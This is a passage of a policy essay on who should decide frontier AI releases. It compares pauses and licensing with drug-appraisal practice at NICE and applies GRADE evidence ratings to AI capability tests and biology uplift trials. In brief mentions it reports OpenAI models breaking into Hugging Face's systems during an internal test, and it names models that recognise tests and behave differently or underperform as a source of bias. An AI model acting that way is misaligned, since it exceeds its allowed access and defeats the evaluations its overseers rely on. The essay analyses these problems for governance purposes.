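- A qualified agency would stop companies from training or deploying models that had reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

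Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he prefers pauses because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. A company can end a pause by improving its safeguards, an incentive that a computing limit doesn't provide. Amodei suggested that a new law could let CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

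Parekh describes the combination of testing and pauses as close to a licence to train. That seems fair, and a regulator has good reason to step in so early. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, when there was no release to block.

A legal requirement would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the law imposed the same wait on all of them, none would fall behind the others because of it.

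Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Under his proposal, companies that complied with the law could still be liable for harm caused by their lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. In the example above, a court could award damages of 99 units against the developer, which would have only 9 units to pay with.

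Other proposals differ mostly over who would enforce the rules. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise as they prove their safeguards work. According to Parekh, they named no role for government. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the president, who prefers that companies police themselves, would normally still have to sign a bill.

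### Objections and replies

Governments may not know enough to decide well. CAISI could question OpenAI's experts about Sol, but officials who rely on a company for explanations may not notice what it leaves out. Embedded evaluators would reduce that dependence. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five leading developers, and that government-run assessment could be faster than building a market of private assessors. Singer and colleagues, who favour California's lighter approach, accept that the state needs stronger evaluation.

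An authority can improve the decision without being better at testing than the developer. In the example above, the developer estimated the risk exactly right but still had reason to release a model that would do more harm than good. An authority with a somewhat worse estimate and the public's limit of 1 per cent would probably have held the model back. If its estimates were bad enough, though, an authority would let dangerous models through and block safe ones.

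The Sol case gives more support to the complaint about political or secret criteria. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that a system without published criteria or appeals lets the government choose which companies reach the market. In November, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that staff at the federal centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office and were doing so. Altman also confirmed in July that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company. Such a stake would let the government profit from releases it was supposed to judge.

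Supporters of outside control can answer that a law could correct these faults of an informal system. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers could train a model on published test questions and attackers could learn from detailed results. But an agency could publish its thresholds, deadlines and reasons without revealing the questions. HTA committees routinely explain their recommendations while keeping some company data confidential. A law can't guarantee that officials will resist pressure from a president, but written reasons would give a court something to review.

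Delay can hurt defenders too. OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, so holding it back may have left some flaws open for longer. Giving defenders early access only partly solves this, because a list of 20 partners will include few hospitals or small businesses, although they benefit if a partner repairs software they use. How much defenders lose also depends on what attackers already have. If attackers can't get a comparable model, defenders lose little by waiting two weeks, but if attackers can download one, the delay mainly hurts people who follow the rules.

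Officials have their own bias toward delay, because the public will blame an agency for a disaster caused by a model it approved but will rarely hear about an attack that a delayed model would have prevented. A deadline limits this bias, but it also lets a model through if the agency is too short of staff to finish its review in time. One compromise would be to allow an extension only if the agency names the unresolved risk and explains why it justifies making defenders wait for the model.

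Foreign competition is the hardest objection for a single country to answer. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would equal between a sixth and a half of it. The actual loss should be smaller, because the wait would restrict only the use of a new model to improve the next one. But the loss would recur with each significant advance.

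Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have the outputs of weaker American models to train on and less advanced methods to steal. This argument is persuasive to the extent that Chinese developers are copying, but it does not apply to progress they make themselves. Mowshowitz adds that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That lead gives an authority some room to impose delays, but the authority would need to keep checking how much of it remained. American licensing also could not stop people from downloading a powerful open-weight model released in China.

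## How health technology assessment bodies reach a decision

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has been an outside authority since 1999, advising the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth paying for. It judges value for money rather than danger. When NICE recommends a treatment, the NHS normally has to fund it within three months, according to the NICE appraisal manual (NICE, 2022, last updated March 2026). NICE recommends 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluates, often after the maker has offered a discount.

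### From scope to guidance

At NICE, the company makes the case for its product, a separate group checks the case, and a committee decides. An AI developer usually does all three itself. The usual steps are below, with dates for Eli Lilly's Alzheimer's drug donanemab taken from the appeal papers on NICE's website.

1. Scope: NICE consults on the question, then fixes which patients the appraisal will cover, which existing care the drug must improve on and which outcomes count (November 2023).
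2. Company submission: the company sends its trial evidence and an economic model (March 2024).
3. Outside critique: an external assessment group, here a team at the University of Southampton, reviews the submission (April 2024).
4. Committee meeting: an independent committee, whose members declare their interests, weighs the submission, the critique and the views of doctors, patients and the NHS (July 2024).
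5. Consultation: NICE publishes draft guidance and takes comments, in this case for four weeks (October to November 2024).
6. Final guidance: the committee considers the comments and makes its recommendation, or asks for another round.

The critics in step 3 are usually academics, but for lecanemab, a similar drug made by Eisai, NICE used a specialist company, Kleijnen Systematic Reviews. Besides commenting on the manufacturer's economic model, the critics change the assumptions they find weak and run it again, so the committee sees both results and can ask why they differ.

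Germany divides the work between two organisations. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) usually assesses a new drug within three months of its launch. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), where health insurers, doctors and hospitals have votes, then takes comments and decides about three months later. It can depart from IQWiG's findings.

Unlike NICE, the G-BA rates how much a drug adds to existing treatment, from a major added benefit to less benefit than the existing treatment, and how certain that rating is. The insurers and the company then use the rating to negotiate a price. Patients can usually get the drug from launch, so a poor rating mostly lowers the price, whereas a refusal by NICE keeps the drug out of routine NHS care.

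The German arrangement makes it easier to tell the evidence from the judgement, because IQWiG and the G-BA publish separate documents that anyone can compare. OpenAI also has one group of staff compile the test results and another judge them, but both groups work for the company whose product is awaiting release.

### The price of a year of health

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), calculated by multiplying years of life by a score for their quality, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as being dead. Two years at 0.5 equal one QALY. The scores usually come from a short questionnaire called EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Researchers convert the answers to a score using the general public's preferences.

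The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs:

ICER = (cost of new treatment − cost of existing care) / (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with existing care)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients on existing care live four years at a quality of 0.6, which gives 2.4 QALYs, and cost the NHS £10,000 each. With a new drug they live five years at 0.7, which gives 3.5 QALYs, and cost £43,000. The drug adds £33,000 and 1.1 QALYs, so its ICER is £30,000 per QALY. If the quality of life with the drug were 0.65, the gain would shrink to 0.85 QALYs and the ICER would rise to about £38,800.

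The NHS has a fixed budget, so money for this drug has to come from other care. If the NHS could produce a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, the same £33,000 would buy 1.65 QALYs, and paying for the drug would leave patients as a whole worse off. A threshold for the ICER is supposed to prevent that.

NICE has raised its cost-effectiveness threshold from £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to £25,000 to £35,000, for both new appraisals and those already under way. It expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result. *The Pharmaceutical Journal* called this the first formal increase since 1999 and linked it to a trade deal with the United States (*NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, 2025).

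The government chose the new range, and NICE defended this by saying that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends. That is a good argument for having one body set a limit and another apply it. The same separation could help with the risk thresholds that some people want for AI, since a company that sets its own limit can change it to suit its next model. But politicians have other aims too. UK ministers wanted the new range to support the drug industry, and a higher limit benefits patients overall only if the new medicines do more good than the care they displace.

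NICE's committees use the range only as a guide, partly because the ICER is an estimate that depends on guesses about how long a drug's effect will last and what treating patients would have cost without it. If the estimate is uncertain, committees are more cautious about recommending a drug whose ICER is above the bottom of the range. They also consider benefits that the QALY doesn't capture, and can give extra weight to severe diseases. For very rare diseases, NICE uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000, because companies struggle to develop drugs for so few patients and to gather evidence on them.

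*NICE's new methods*, an analysis of the approach NICE adopted in 2022, notes that committees have been willing to go above the usual range for the sake of fairness. But ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) found that committees used a limit at the low end of the range, or below £20,000, in 56 per cent of topics. The ABPI, which represents drug companies and would like committees to be more generous, also found that in 70 per cent of topics in 2024–25 the ICER behind the decision was closer to the outside group's estimate than to the company's.

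### A fixed list of questions

NICE committees explain their decisions mostly in prose. Many panels that write medical guidelines instead use a form called the evidence-to-decision framework, developed by GRADE, an international group of researchers. The panel answers the same questions each time and records its judgement, the evidence and any further considerations for each one. The usual version for a clinical recommendation has twelve questions. GRADE wrote them for health care, and the second column shows only one way of adapting them to the release of an AI model.

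| GRADE question | Possible question about an AI release |
|---|---|
| Is the problem a priority? | What need would this release meet? |
| How large are the desirable effects? | How much would users gain over the models they already have? |
| How large are the undesirable effects? | How much harm could people or the model do with the safeguards in place? |
| How certain is the evidence on these effects? | How well do the tests support both estimates? |
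| Do people differ in how they value the main outcomes? | Would the people exposed to the risk weigh it as the developer does? |
| Does the balance of effects favour the option? | Is release better than waiting or restricting access? |
| How large are the costs? | What would filters and monitoring cost? |
| How certain is the evidence on costs? | Has anyone run these safeguards at this scale? |
| Is the option cost-effective? | Would a narrower release keep most of the benefit? |
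| What would happen to health equity? | Who would get access, and who would bear the risk? |
| Is the option acceptable to the people affected? | Would customers, governments and the public accept it? |
| Is it feasible? | Can the developer keep the safeguards working? |

The panel moves from the answers to a recommendation without using a formula. It can recommend an option or recommend against it, strongly or conditionally in each case, or it can conditionally recommend either the option or its alternative. A strong recommendation means that nearly everyone in the situation should follow it, and a conditional one means that the right choice depends on circumstances. In a version for funding decisions, the panel can also limit a treatment to certain patients, or make funding depend on a lower price or further research.

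Researchers know more about how panels use the framework than about whether it changes their recommendations. In 2016 Neumann and colleagues reported the views of methodologists who had worked with 15 guideline panels. Most liked the framework and thought it made complicated discussions more orderly, but they found some parts unclear, including the balance of benefits and harms. In 2018 Li and colleagues analysed the discussions of five panels writing guidelines on blood clots and found that members discussed the framework's criteria.

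A 2019 survey of eight such panels by Djulbegovic and colleagues found that members who favoured a treatment were more likely to recommend it strongly if they considered the evidence more certain, but certainty made no clear difference when members opposed a treatment. The panels filled in the same form for every decision, yet they seem to have applied one of its main criteria unevenly.

None of these studies compared panels that used the framework with similar panels that didn't. The studies give an AI developer good reason to expect a more complete discussion and a clearer record, but little reason to expect a different decision. The record would still have been useful for some of the releases described earlier. For example, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* cited the benefits of the company's work to justify it, but didn't compare a particular release with a three-month delay. A form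 with a blank space for that comparison would have made the omission obvious.

### Two drugs with licences but no funding

Lecanemab and donanemab remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. On 22 August 2024 the UK became the first country in Europe to approve lecanemab. The same day, NICE announced that lecanemab's benefits were too small to justify the cost (Moran, 2024, *UK clears Leqembi for Alzheimer’s; NHS unlikely to embrace cost*).

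NICE accepts in *Lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2025) that lecanemab works. In the main trial, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease received either the drug or a placebo. After 18 months, those on the drug had worsened by 1.21 points on a scale of memory and daily functioning, compared with 1.66 points for those on the placebo, so the drug slowed the decline by 27 per cent. It slowed the decline by about a third in the group covered by the licence, which excludes people with two copies of the APOE4 gene.

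The trial measured the drug's effect, but experts disagreed about whether patients would notice it and how much it was worth. The UK Faculty of Public Health cited research that put the smallest worthwhile difference at 0.98 points for people with mild impairment and 1.63 for those with mild dementia, both well above the 0.45 in the trial. Professional bodies for psychiatrists and neurologists replied that the drug delayed decline by four to six months, which they considered meaningful. Patient representatives pointed out that any delay means more time driving, socialising and living independently.

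The economic estimates were much further apart. Eisai calculated an ICER of £29,706 per QALY, the outside group £82,719, and the committee, using its preferred assumptions, £93,769. All three relied on the same main trial but differed over matters such as how long the effect would last after treatment stopped, how to count the burden on carers and how much each hospital infusion would cost.

The cost of infusions shows how much one of these assumptions can matter. The committee accepted an NHS estimate of £432 per infusion. Patients need one every two weeks, so the infusions cost about £11,200 a year, excluding the price of the drug. At £25,000 per QALY, and ignoring savings elsewhere, the treatment would have to produce 0.45 QALYs per year of use to justify the infusion costs alone. Eisai pointed out that with some combinations of assumptions, lecanemab might not be cost-effective even if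 the company supplied it for free.

Because so much was uncertain, the committee set the acceptable ICER at about £20,000, the bottom of the range at the time. Even Eisai's estimate was above that, and it would still be above the bottom of the new range. The committee also judged the risk of a mistaken recommendation too great, because it would take staff and scanners from other patients in return for a small benefit. It rejected temporary funding while Eisai collected more data, since the data were unlikely to show a much larger benefit. In June 2025 NICE issued final draft guidance against both drugs.

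Both companies appealed, and panels heard the cases in January 2026. NICE's *Advice on donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026) records that the panel upheld four of Lilly's complaints. Lilly had received the NHS document explaining the infusion costs only four days before the final committee meeting, and its consultants later needed 58 hours to analyse it. Lilly had also not been given a proper chance to respond to a critique of its long-term data. The panel saw too little evidence that the committee had considered the cost of unpaid care, and found the committee's treatment of carers' quality of life unreasonable.

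The last complaint was about the standard questionnaire. In the study that the committee preferred, carers scored 0.80 when the patient had mild Alzheimer's disease and 0.76 when it was severe. A patient with severe disease may be incontinent and unable to hold a conversation, so a fall of only 0.04 for the carer is hard to believe. The committee knew the figure was probably too low and tried to compensate by counting 1.8 carers for each patient, but this raises the loss to only 0.07. The panel called it "illogical" to keep using the questionnaire when other evidence and expert opinion pointed to a much larger effect.

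The committee had a respectable reason for keeping the standard measure. If it dropped the measure whenever a company disliked the result, companies would look for measures that favoured their own drugs, and NICE could no longer compare drugs fairly. But consistency is much less valuable when everyone involved knows that the measure doesn't capture what they care about. AI developers face the same problem when a standard test stops distinguishing between strong models.

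In the lecanemab case, NICE's panel upheld two complaints, one about the late document and one about carers, and dismissed the rest. The panels sent both cases back to the committee without recommending funding for either drug, and NICE opened a new consultation on 31 March 2026.

The committee met for the fourth time on 8 July. Three weeks later, Eisai had accepted the committee's assumptions as the basis for price talks with the NHS, but Lilly had not, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer’s drugs* (2026). In November the NHS still did not routinely pay for either drug. BriefTea's *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends Dementia Drug Block*, a summary of a report in *The Telegraph*, reports that the former prime minister, dementia specialists and former health ministers called for a dedicated fund for such drugs.

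Other countries have also refused. In October 2026 Spain's health ministry rejected the companies' objections and kept both drugs out of public funding (Redacción Médica, *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los fármacos para el alzhéimer*, 2026). Denmark's Medicines Council turned down donanemab on 25 November. It was unsure how much the drug delays the disease and noted that the side effects can be serious (B.T., *Medicinrådet anbefaler ikke Eli Lilly-medicin mod Alzheimers*, 2026). These refusals make it less likely that the English one came from a peculiarity of NICE's methods, although they don't show that NICE's figure for carers was right.

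### Where the comparison breaks down

HTA normally starts after a regulator has judged a drug safe enough to use. When lecanemab was licensed, the neurologist Liz Coulthard told the Science Media Centre that the regulator had deemed it safe, with caveats about who could receive it, while NICE faced the difficult question of whether its effect was worth the money. An AI developer has to answer both questions at once. Drug licensing is the closer model for deciding whether a danger is tolerable, while HTA is more useful for judging whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

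The two kinds of decision also differ in how easily a mistake can be reversed. If NICE wrongly recommends a drug, the NHS wastes money until someone notices, and it can then stop paying. If a developer wrongly lets people download a dangerous model, it can't recall the copies they have downloaded.

QALYs also suit average effects better than rare catastrophes. Suppose a new model gives 100 million people a benefit worth 0.001 QALYs each, or about nine hours of full health, for a total of 100,000 QALYs. Suppose the release also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills ten million people, a loss of 300 million QALYs. The expected loss is 30,000 QALYs, so the release has an expected net gain of 70,000. Many people would still refuse to take that chance, particularly on behalf of others.

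The Dutch nuclear limits described earlier reflect this reluctance. They require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely, whereas ten times less likely would be enough in a sum of QALYs. A developer could add a separate limit for the worst outcomes, as some safety researchers suggest, but then the most important part of the decision would no longer be based on QALYs.

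The third difference is that people who want to misuse an AI model adapt to its safeguards, so a good red-teaming result can go out of date even if the model does not change. Most diseases respond to a drug next year much as they did in the trial, although bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

HTA is slow as well. NICE began work on the scope of its lecanemab appraisal in March 2023 and had not finished the appraisal more than three and a half years later. pharmaphorum's *UK pilots shorter NICE appraisal for new medicines* reported in November 2026 that NICE and the NHS were testing a way to cut the initial assessment of promising medicines from twelve months to six. OpenAI released Astra about ten weeks after it began previewing GPT-5.6 Sol. A six-month assessment of Sol would have ended after customers had moved on to a much more capable model.

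### Practices that would still work for AI

A developer could copy the scope fairly easily by writing down, before testing ends, which release it is considering, for which users, with which safeguards and compared with which alternative. The comparison matters most, because a model may look worth releasing to everyone if the only alternative is to abandon it, but not if the developer could give it to vetted defenders first and wait two months before a wider release. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro were unsure which decision it supported, and a written scope would have made that clear.

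The outside critique is also worth copying, if the critics can rework the analysis. The outside group's estimate for lecanemab was almost three times the company's because the group changed the assumptions. The reviewers who examined Anthropic's August case on misalignment had only the finished report, so they could question its reasoning but not recalculate its results. To do what NICE's critics do, they would have needed the underlying results and any risk model, and the developer's decision-makers would have had to see their findings before the release.

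NICE's rule on uncertainty suits AI even better than medicine. The committee must consider how likely it is to be wrong and who would suffer if it were, and it lowered the maximum ICER it would accept for lecanemab because the evidence was weak. An AI developer could lower the risk it will accept when its tests are poor, and explain which mistake it is trying hardest to avoid. OpenAI did something similar when it tightened its controls on Astra before it had confirmed Critical capability.

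Consultation is harder to transfer. Four weeks of public comment on every model would be a long delay in this industry, and publishing some of the evidence would help attackers. But most useful outside comments don't depend on the final scores. A developer could consult publicly on its scope and its criteria for acceptable risk while still training the model, then give a small group of vetted reviewers several days with the draft decision. This second stage could be too short, as the donanemab appeal shows. Four days was not enough for a company with ample money and a strong interest in reading the document closely.

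### When the product keeps changing

All of these practices assume that the product on sale is the same one that was assessed. A drug tablet's contents stay the same from year to year, but an AI system may change, and NICE expects to appraise more AI systems. It commissioned a study of the problem. The resulting report, NICE Decision Support Unit's *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies (‘Frontier AI’)*, describes its subject as highly capable general-purpose models. It is about AI as a tool for health care, not dangerous capabilities, but in both cases the system may change after it is assessed.

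*Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as any AI technology, whatever its size or novelty, whose effects depend heavily on how people set it up and which changes in important ways after deployment. The paper's example is an assistant built into patient records. The assistant's effects depend on which data it can reach, whether a doctor must approve what it writes and whether it can trigger further actions. The supplier can update it remotely, so the same named product may behave differently from one month to the next.

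A good study may stop applying because the product has changed, a problem that has been called "evidence decay". HTA bodies already revisit old guidance, but often at fixed intervals, which are poorly suited to a product that may change several times between reviews or not at all. Some changes are also hard to see from outside, because a supplier can alter a prompt, a data source or a safeguard without changing the version number.

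Hill and colleagues make twelve recommendations. NICE should tie its guidance to a particular version, configuration and use, and state in advance which changes will trigger a review. Suppliers should submit a plan for how they will test and announce changes. NICE should assess the software together with the people who use it, since a tool that is safe when doctors check its output may be dangerous when they don't. If a product changes often, NICE could make its recommendation conditional on monitoring and on explicit criteria for stopping.

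Hill and colleagues think NICE could soon demand better comparisons and clearer disclosure, because it already does much of this. They think it would be harder to tie guidance to a specific version of a product, and harder still to require a full specification of the system or a plan for changes. The measures that deal most directly with a changing product are therefore among those NICE is least ready to adopt, so AI developers can't take a finished method for handling such changes from HTA.

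Developers have an advantage over NICE because they make the changes themselves and can know about every one. A release decision could name the model version, filters, tools and group of users it covers, and require a new decision when any of them changes beyond a stated limit. The users and filters matter as much as the version. Astra wrote most of the demonstration exploits that OpenAI's testers requested when they had the access given to vetted defenders, but hardly any on its standard terms. A decision that named only "Astra" would not have distinguished between the two.

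## How much a capability test can show

A release decision depends on tests that may be wrong, however carefully it specifies the model, filters and users. Supporters of the four views disagree about how good those tests need to be. A threshold rule needs tests that accurately measure what a model can do, because a misleadingly low score would let the developer skip the protections. Supporters of the other views say their approaches can work with weaker tests. In a written case, staff can admit that a test is poor and rely on the safeguards instead. A risk estimate can have a wide range to reflect the uncertainty, and an outside authority can demand more testing.

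A poor capability test does little harm when the argument for release is that safeguards would stop misuse, as in Anthropic's case on known biological weapons. But if a developer argues that its model is too weak to be dangerous, the argument depends on the tests, whether it appears in a safety case, a risk estimate or an application to a regulator. Threshold rules can also work with inaccurate tests if the developer applies the protections whenever it can't rule a capability out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, though this will restrict some harmless models.

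### Rating the certainty of evidence

GRADE, the group that developed the evidence-to-decision framework, also has a method for rating how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs*, a health review that uses the method, reprints the definitions of its four levels. In short, they are:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
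| High | Reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from other studies starts with a low one. Reviewers then consider five reasons for lowering the rating. In the table below, the middle column explains each reason, following *Accuracy of epilepsy screening tools in community and primary care settings*, the plan for another review. The last column gives a counterpart in AI testing.

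| Reason | In health research | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in a study's design or conduct distort its result | Testers fail to draw out the model's best performance, or the model recognises the test and behaves differently |
| Inconsistency | Studies of the same question disagree, and nobody can explain why | Scores change with the prompt, the software or the person grading |
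| Indirectness | The people, treatment, comparison or outcome differ from those in the question | Tasks stand in for the real danger, or the testers used an older model |
| Imprecision | Few patients or events leave a wide range of possible effects | Testers make few runs, or a trial has few participants |
| Publication bias | Researchers publish positive results more often than null ones | A developer reports some tests and leaves out others |

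Reviewers can't apply these reasons until they have stated exactly what they want to know. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues) tells them to specify the population, intervention, comparison and outcome first, and then judge how far the studies differ from that target. To judge imprecision, reviewers following *Core GRADE 2* (2025) choose the smallest effect that would matter to patients, and lower the rating if the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, crosses that threshold.

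The same AI test can deserve different certainty ratings for different claims. A virology question set may give high certainty about how well a model answers such questions. But its rating as evidence of uplift should start at low, because the test doesn't compare people who have the model with people who don't, and should then drop further because the evidence is indirect.

Anthropic met most of these problems when it tested Mythos 5.1 before its September release. The model's refusals lowered its scores on some biology tests, so Anthropic used results from an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic also updated its software for the virology questions. With the new software, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. In the expert red-teaming, two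 chemists found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero out of four.

The change of software makes little difference to the decision, because all those scores are far above the experts' average of 0.221. The chemists' disagreement is more serious, because with so few ratings, one more expert could have changed the overall impression.

Anthropic also plans to drop an automated test of whether a model can get dangerous DNA designs past DNA manufacturers' screening systems. The grader may pass designs that would not work and reject some that would. Several major developers use *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents that includes a task of the same kind. The leading models match or exceed human experts on the benchmark. Those scores are good evidence that models can do the work as graded, but weaker evidence that the designs would function.

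### The same models on paper and in the laboratory

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Such a model might therefore give a novice expert-level help. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested whether access to LLMs helped novices in practice. This was the 153-participant laboratory trial that CSIS reported, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

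The participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included o3, and the researchers had their safety filters turned off. The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks resembling parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

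Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the group that had the internet but no AI (6.6 per cent). On one of the three, growing human cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded and 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (plausible range 0.7 to 2.6).

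Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts who could use the internet but not AI had scores on four of the task sets, and novices with AI beat them on three.

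This study had a weaker design. Only ten people worked on the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having AI and not having it, and a few participants found some of the questions online. But chance or cheating is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Newer models don't explain it either, since both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two results, suggests that AI may help people much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

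This is partly because laboratory work takes skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. In one task, the AI group asked for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Anthropic's red-teamers saw something similar with Mythos 5.1, whose errors tended to go uncorrected unless the user knew enough to challenge them.

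People may also not have used the models to their full potential. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often outscored the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. However, participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so urging people to use it more might not have helped.

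A trial like this measures the model and its users together. That helps in estimating what an ordinary novice can do now, because novices outside the trial also use AI badly. But a determined attacker might practise for a year, and somebody might build tools that make the model easier to use. METR warns that trials may therefore underestimate what a model enables people to do outside the study.

### Rating the laboratory trial

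The Active Site trial is a good one to rate because the researchers published so much about how they ran it. The table gives two ratings of the evidence for the claim that access to AI makes no important difference to whether novices complete the three core tasks. One rating is for the mid-2025 models in the trial, and the other is for a new model that a developer wants to release in December 2026.

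| Reason | What happened in the trial | Mid-2025 models | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Randomised trial | High | High |
| Risk of bias | Blinded graders, and similar drop-out in both groups | No change | No change |
| Inconsistency | No second trial of this size to compare | No change | No change |
| Indirectness | Models from mid-2025 | No change | Down one level |
| Imprecision | Only nine people completed the core tasks | Down two levels | Down two levels |
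| Publication bias | Registered in advance and published despite the null result | No change | No change |
| **Rating** | | **Low** | **Very low** |

The trial has some risk of bias, but too little to lower the rating. Participants inevitably knew whether they had AI. Thirteen people in the AI group and 12 in the internet group missed too many sessions or left, and the main analysis counted them as not finishing. The researchers also lowered the mark for one task after the study, but before they knew which group each result came from. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

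Imprecision is the main problem. The ratio of the chance of success with AI to the chance without it has a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6 per cent of the internet group finished, the true figure with AI could plausibly be between about 2 and 17 per cent. If a rise of five percentage points would matter to a security official, the trial can't rule out an important effect. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a set of answers to reviewers' questions, allows a reduction of three levels when a sample is far too small. A stricter reviewer might apply that reduction here, which would make both ratings very low.

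The age of the evidence makes the result less certain for a new model. An estimate for a real attack should be lower still, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

A low rating doesn't mean Active Site ran a poor study. The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, in which case 150 people would have been enough. But the tasks were much harder than they and their advisers expected.

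### Why failing to find a capability proves less

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task. When Astra built a working attack on a browser, OpenAI didn't need to see it happen again to know that it was possible. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with those tools and prompts, in the time the testers had.

Repeating the test helps, but slowly. A model with a true success rate of 26 per cent would still fail a task ten times out of ten about one time in 20. A model with a 5 per cent success rate would fail 60 times in a row about as often. But an attacker who can make 60 attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance, has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation assumes that the attacker is no better than the testers at using the model.

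Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what else has to be true before a failed test shows that a model is safe:

- The testers have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task could not succeed at the dangerous one by some other route.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

The paper suggests that developers might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people, since testers can study what attackers do and can give themselves better access than attackers will have. It finds no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would think of. It proposes that regulators require developers to publish and defend these assumptions. Publishing and defending them would be useful even without a regulator, because outsiders could see which assumption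 a reassuring result depends on.

Uplift trials have a similar weakness. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks in the Active Site trial, a trial of that size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it, so a null result was likely even if AI helped a good deal. Hong and colleagues say that the low completion rates limit what anyone can learn from their main result.

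Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Some used Beam, the company's new model, and others used Kimi K3, an existing one. Reflection noted the small sample and an extreme outlier but still concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors." Both limitations were reasons to draw a weaker conclusion. Participants also relied entirely on the model they were given, so the trial could at best show whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3. To find out whether either model gave uplift, Reflection would have needed a comparison group with no model.

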